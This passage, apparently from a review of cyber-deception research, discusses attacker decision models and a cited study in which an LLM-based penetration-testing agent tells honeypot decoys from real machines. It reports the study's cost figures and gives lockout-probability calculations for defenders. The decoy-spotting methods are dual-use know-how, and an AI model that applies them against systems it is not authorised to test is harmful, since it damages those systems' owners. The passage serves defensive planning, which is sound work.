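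Scanning again gives the agent only limited help, because two machines with the same consistent disguise will return the same answers to a second scan. Repeated scans are useful when the disguise has a flaw, such as the unnaturally regular sequence numbers of Miyamoto's Windows disguise.

Turner, Guidetti and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive Model for Modelling Attacker Decision-Making in Cyber-Deception*, propose a formula that captures this. An attacker's willingness to engage with a target is

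(*B* − *S*) − *R*(*E* − *D*),

where *B* is belief in the target's value, *S* is scepticism, *R* is the amount of reconnaissance, *E* is experience with deception and *D* is the quality of the disguise. More reconnaissance discourages the attacker if experience exceeds the quality of the disguise, and encourages the attacker if it does not. Turner and colleagues planned capture-the-flag experiments to test the model.

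Trying an exploit gives an attacker much better evidence of whether a machine is real than another scan does. In *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots*, Xie, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026) tested an agent on 12 real machines and 8 decoys. The agent identified three decoys from the names and versions of their services, four from closer study of their network responses, and all eight from checks made after breaking in. The last result partly reflects the set-up, in which only the real machines could send data out.

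These attempts were also cheap. Checking for a decoy after each break-in reduced the average amount wasted on each decoy from 50 cents to 4 cents. With a budget of $5, the agent broke into an average of 3.66 real machines, or about $1.40 per machine, including the cost of failures. Computing costs this low will rarely stop an attacker from trying every disguised machine.

The defender then has to rely on noticing the failed attempts. Suppose ten machines look alike, the agent's exploit works on only one, and each failure has a probability *d* of getting the agent locked out. The agent tries the machines in random order, so its chance of success is

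[1 − (1 − *d*)¹⁰] / (10*d*).

| Chance that a failed attempt leads to a lockout | Agent's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 5% | 80% |
| 20% | 45% |
| 50% | 20% |
| 100% | 10% |

The last row matches the masking games in which the attacker gets only one attempt. In the other rows, the agent does better than an informed attacker with a single attempt, even if the agent knows nothing about the masking scheme. A defender who expects such agents should therefore plan for both repeated attempts and attackers who know the scheme. Locking an agent out may also be difficult. Roh and colleagues point out that an attacker who changes identity starts again as a new client if the defence recognises clients by their session or address.
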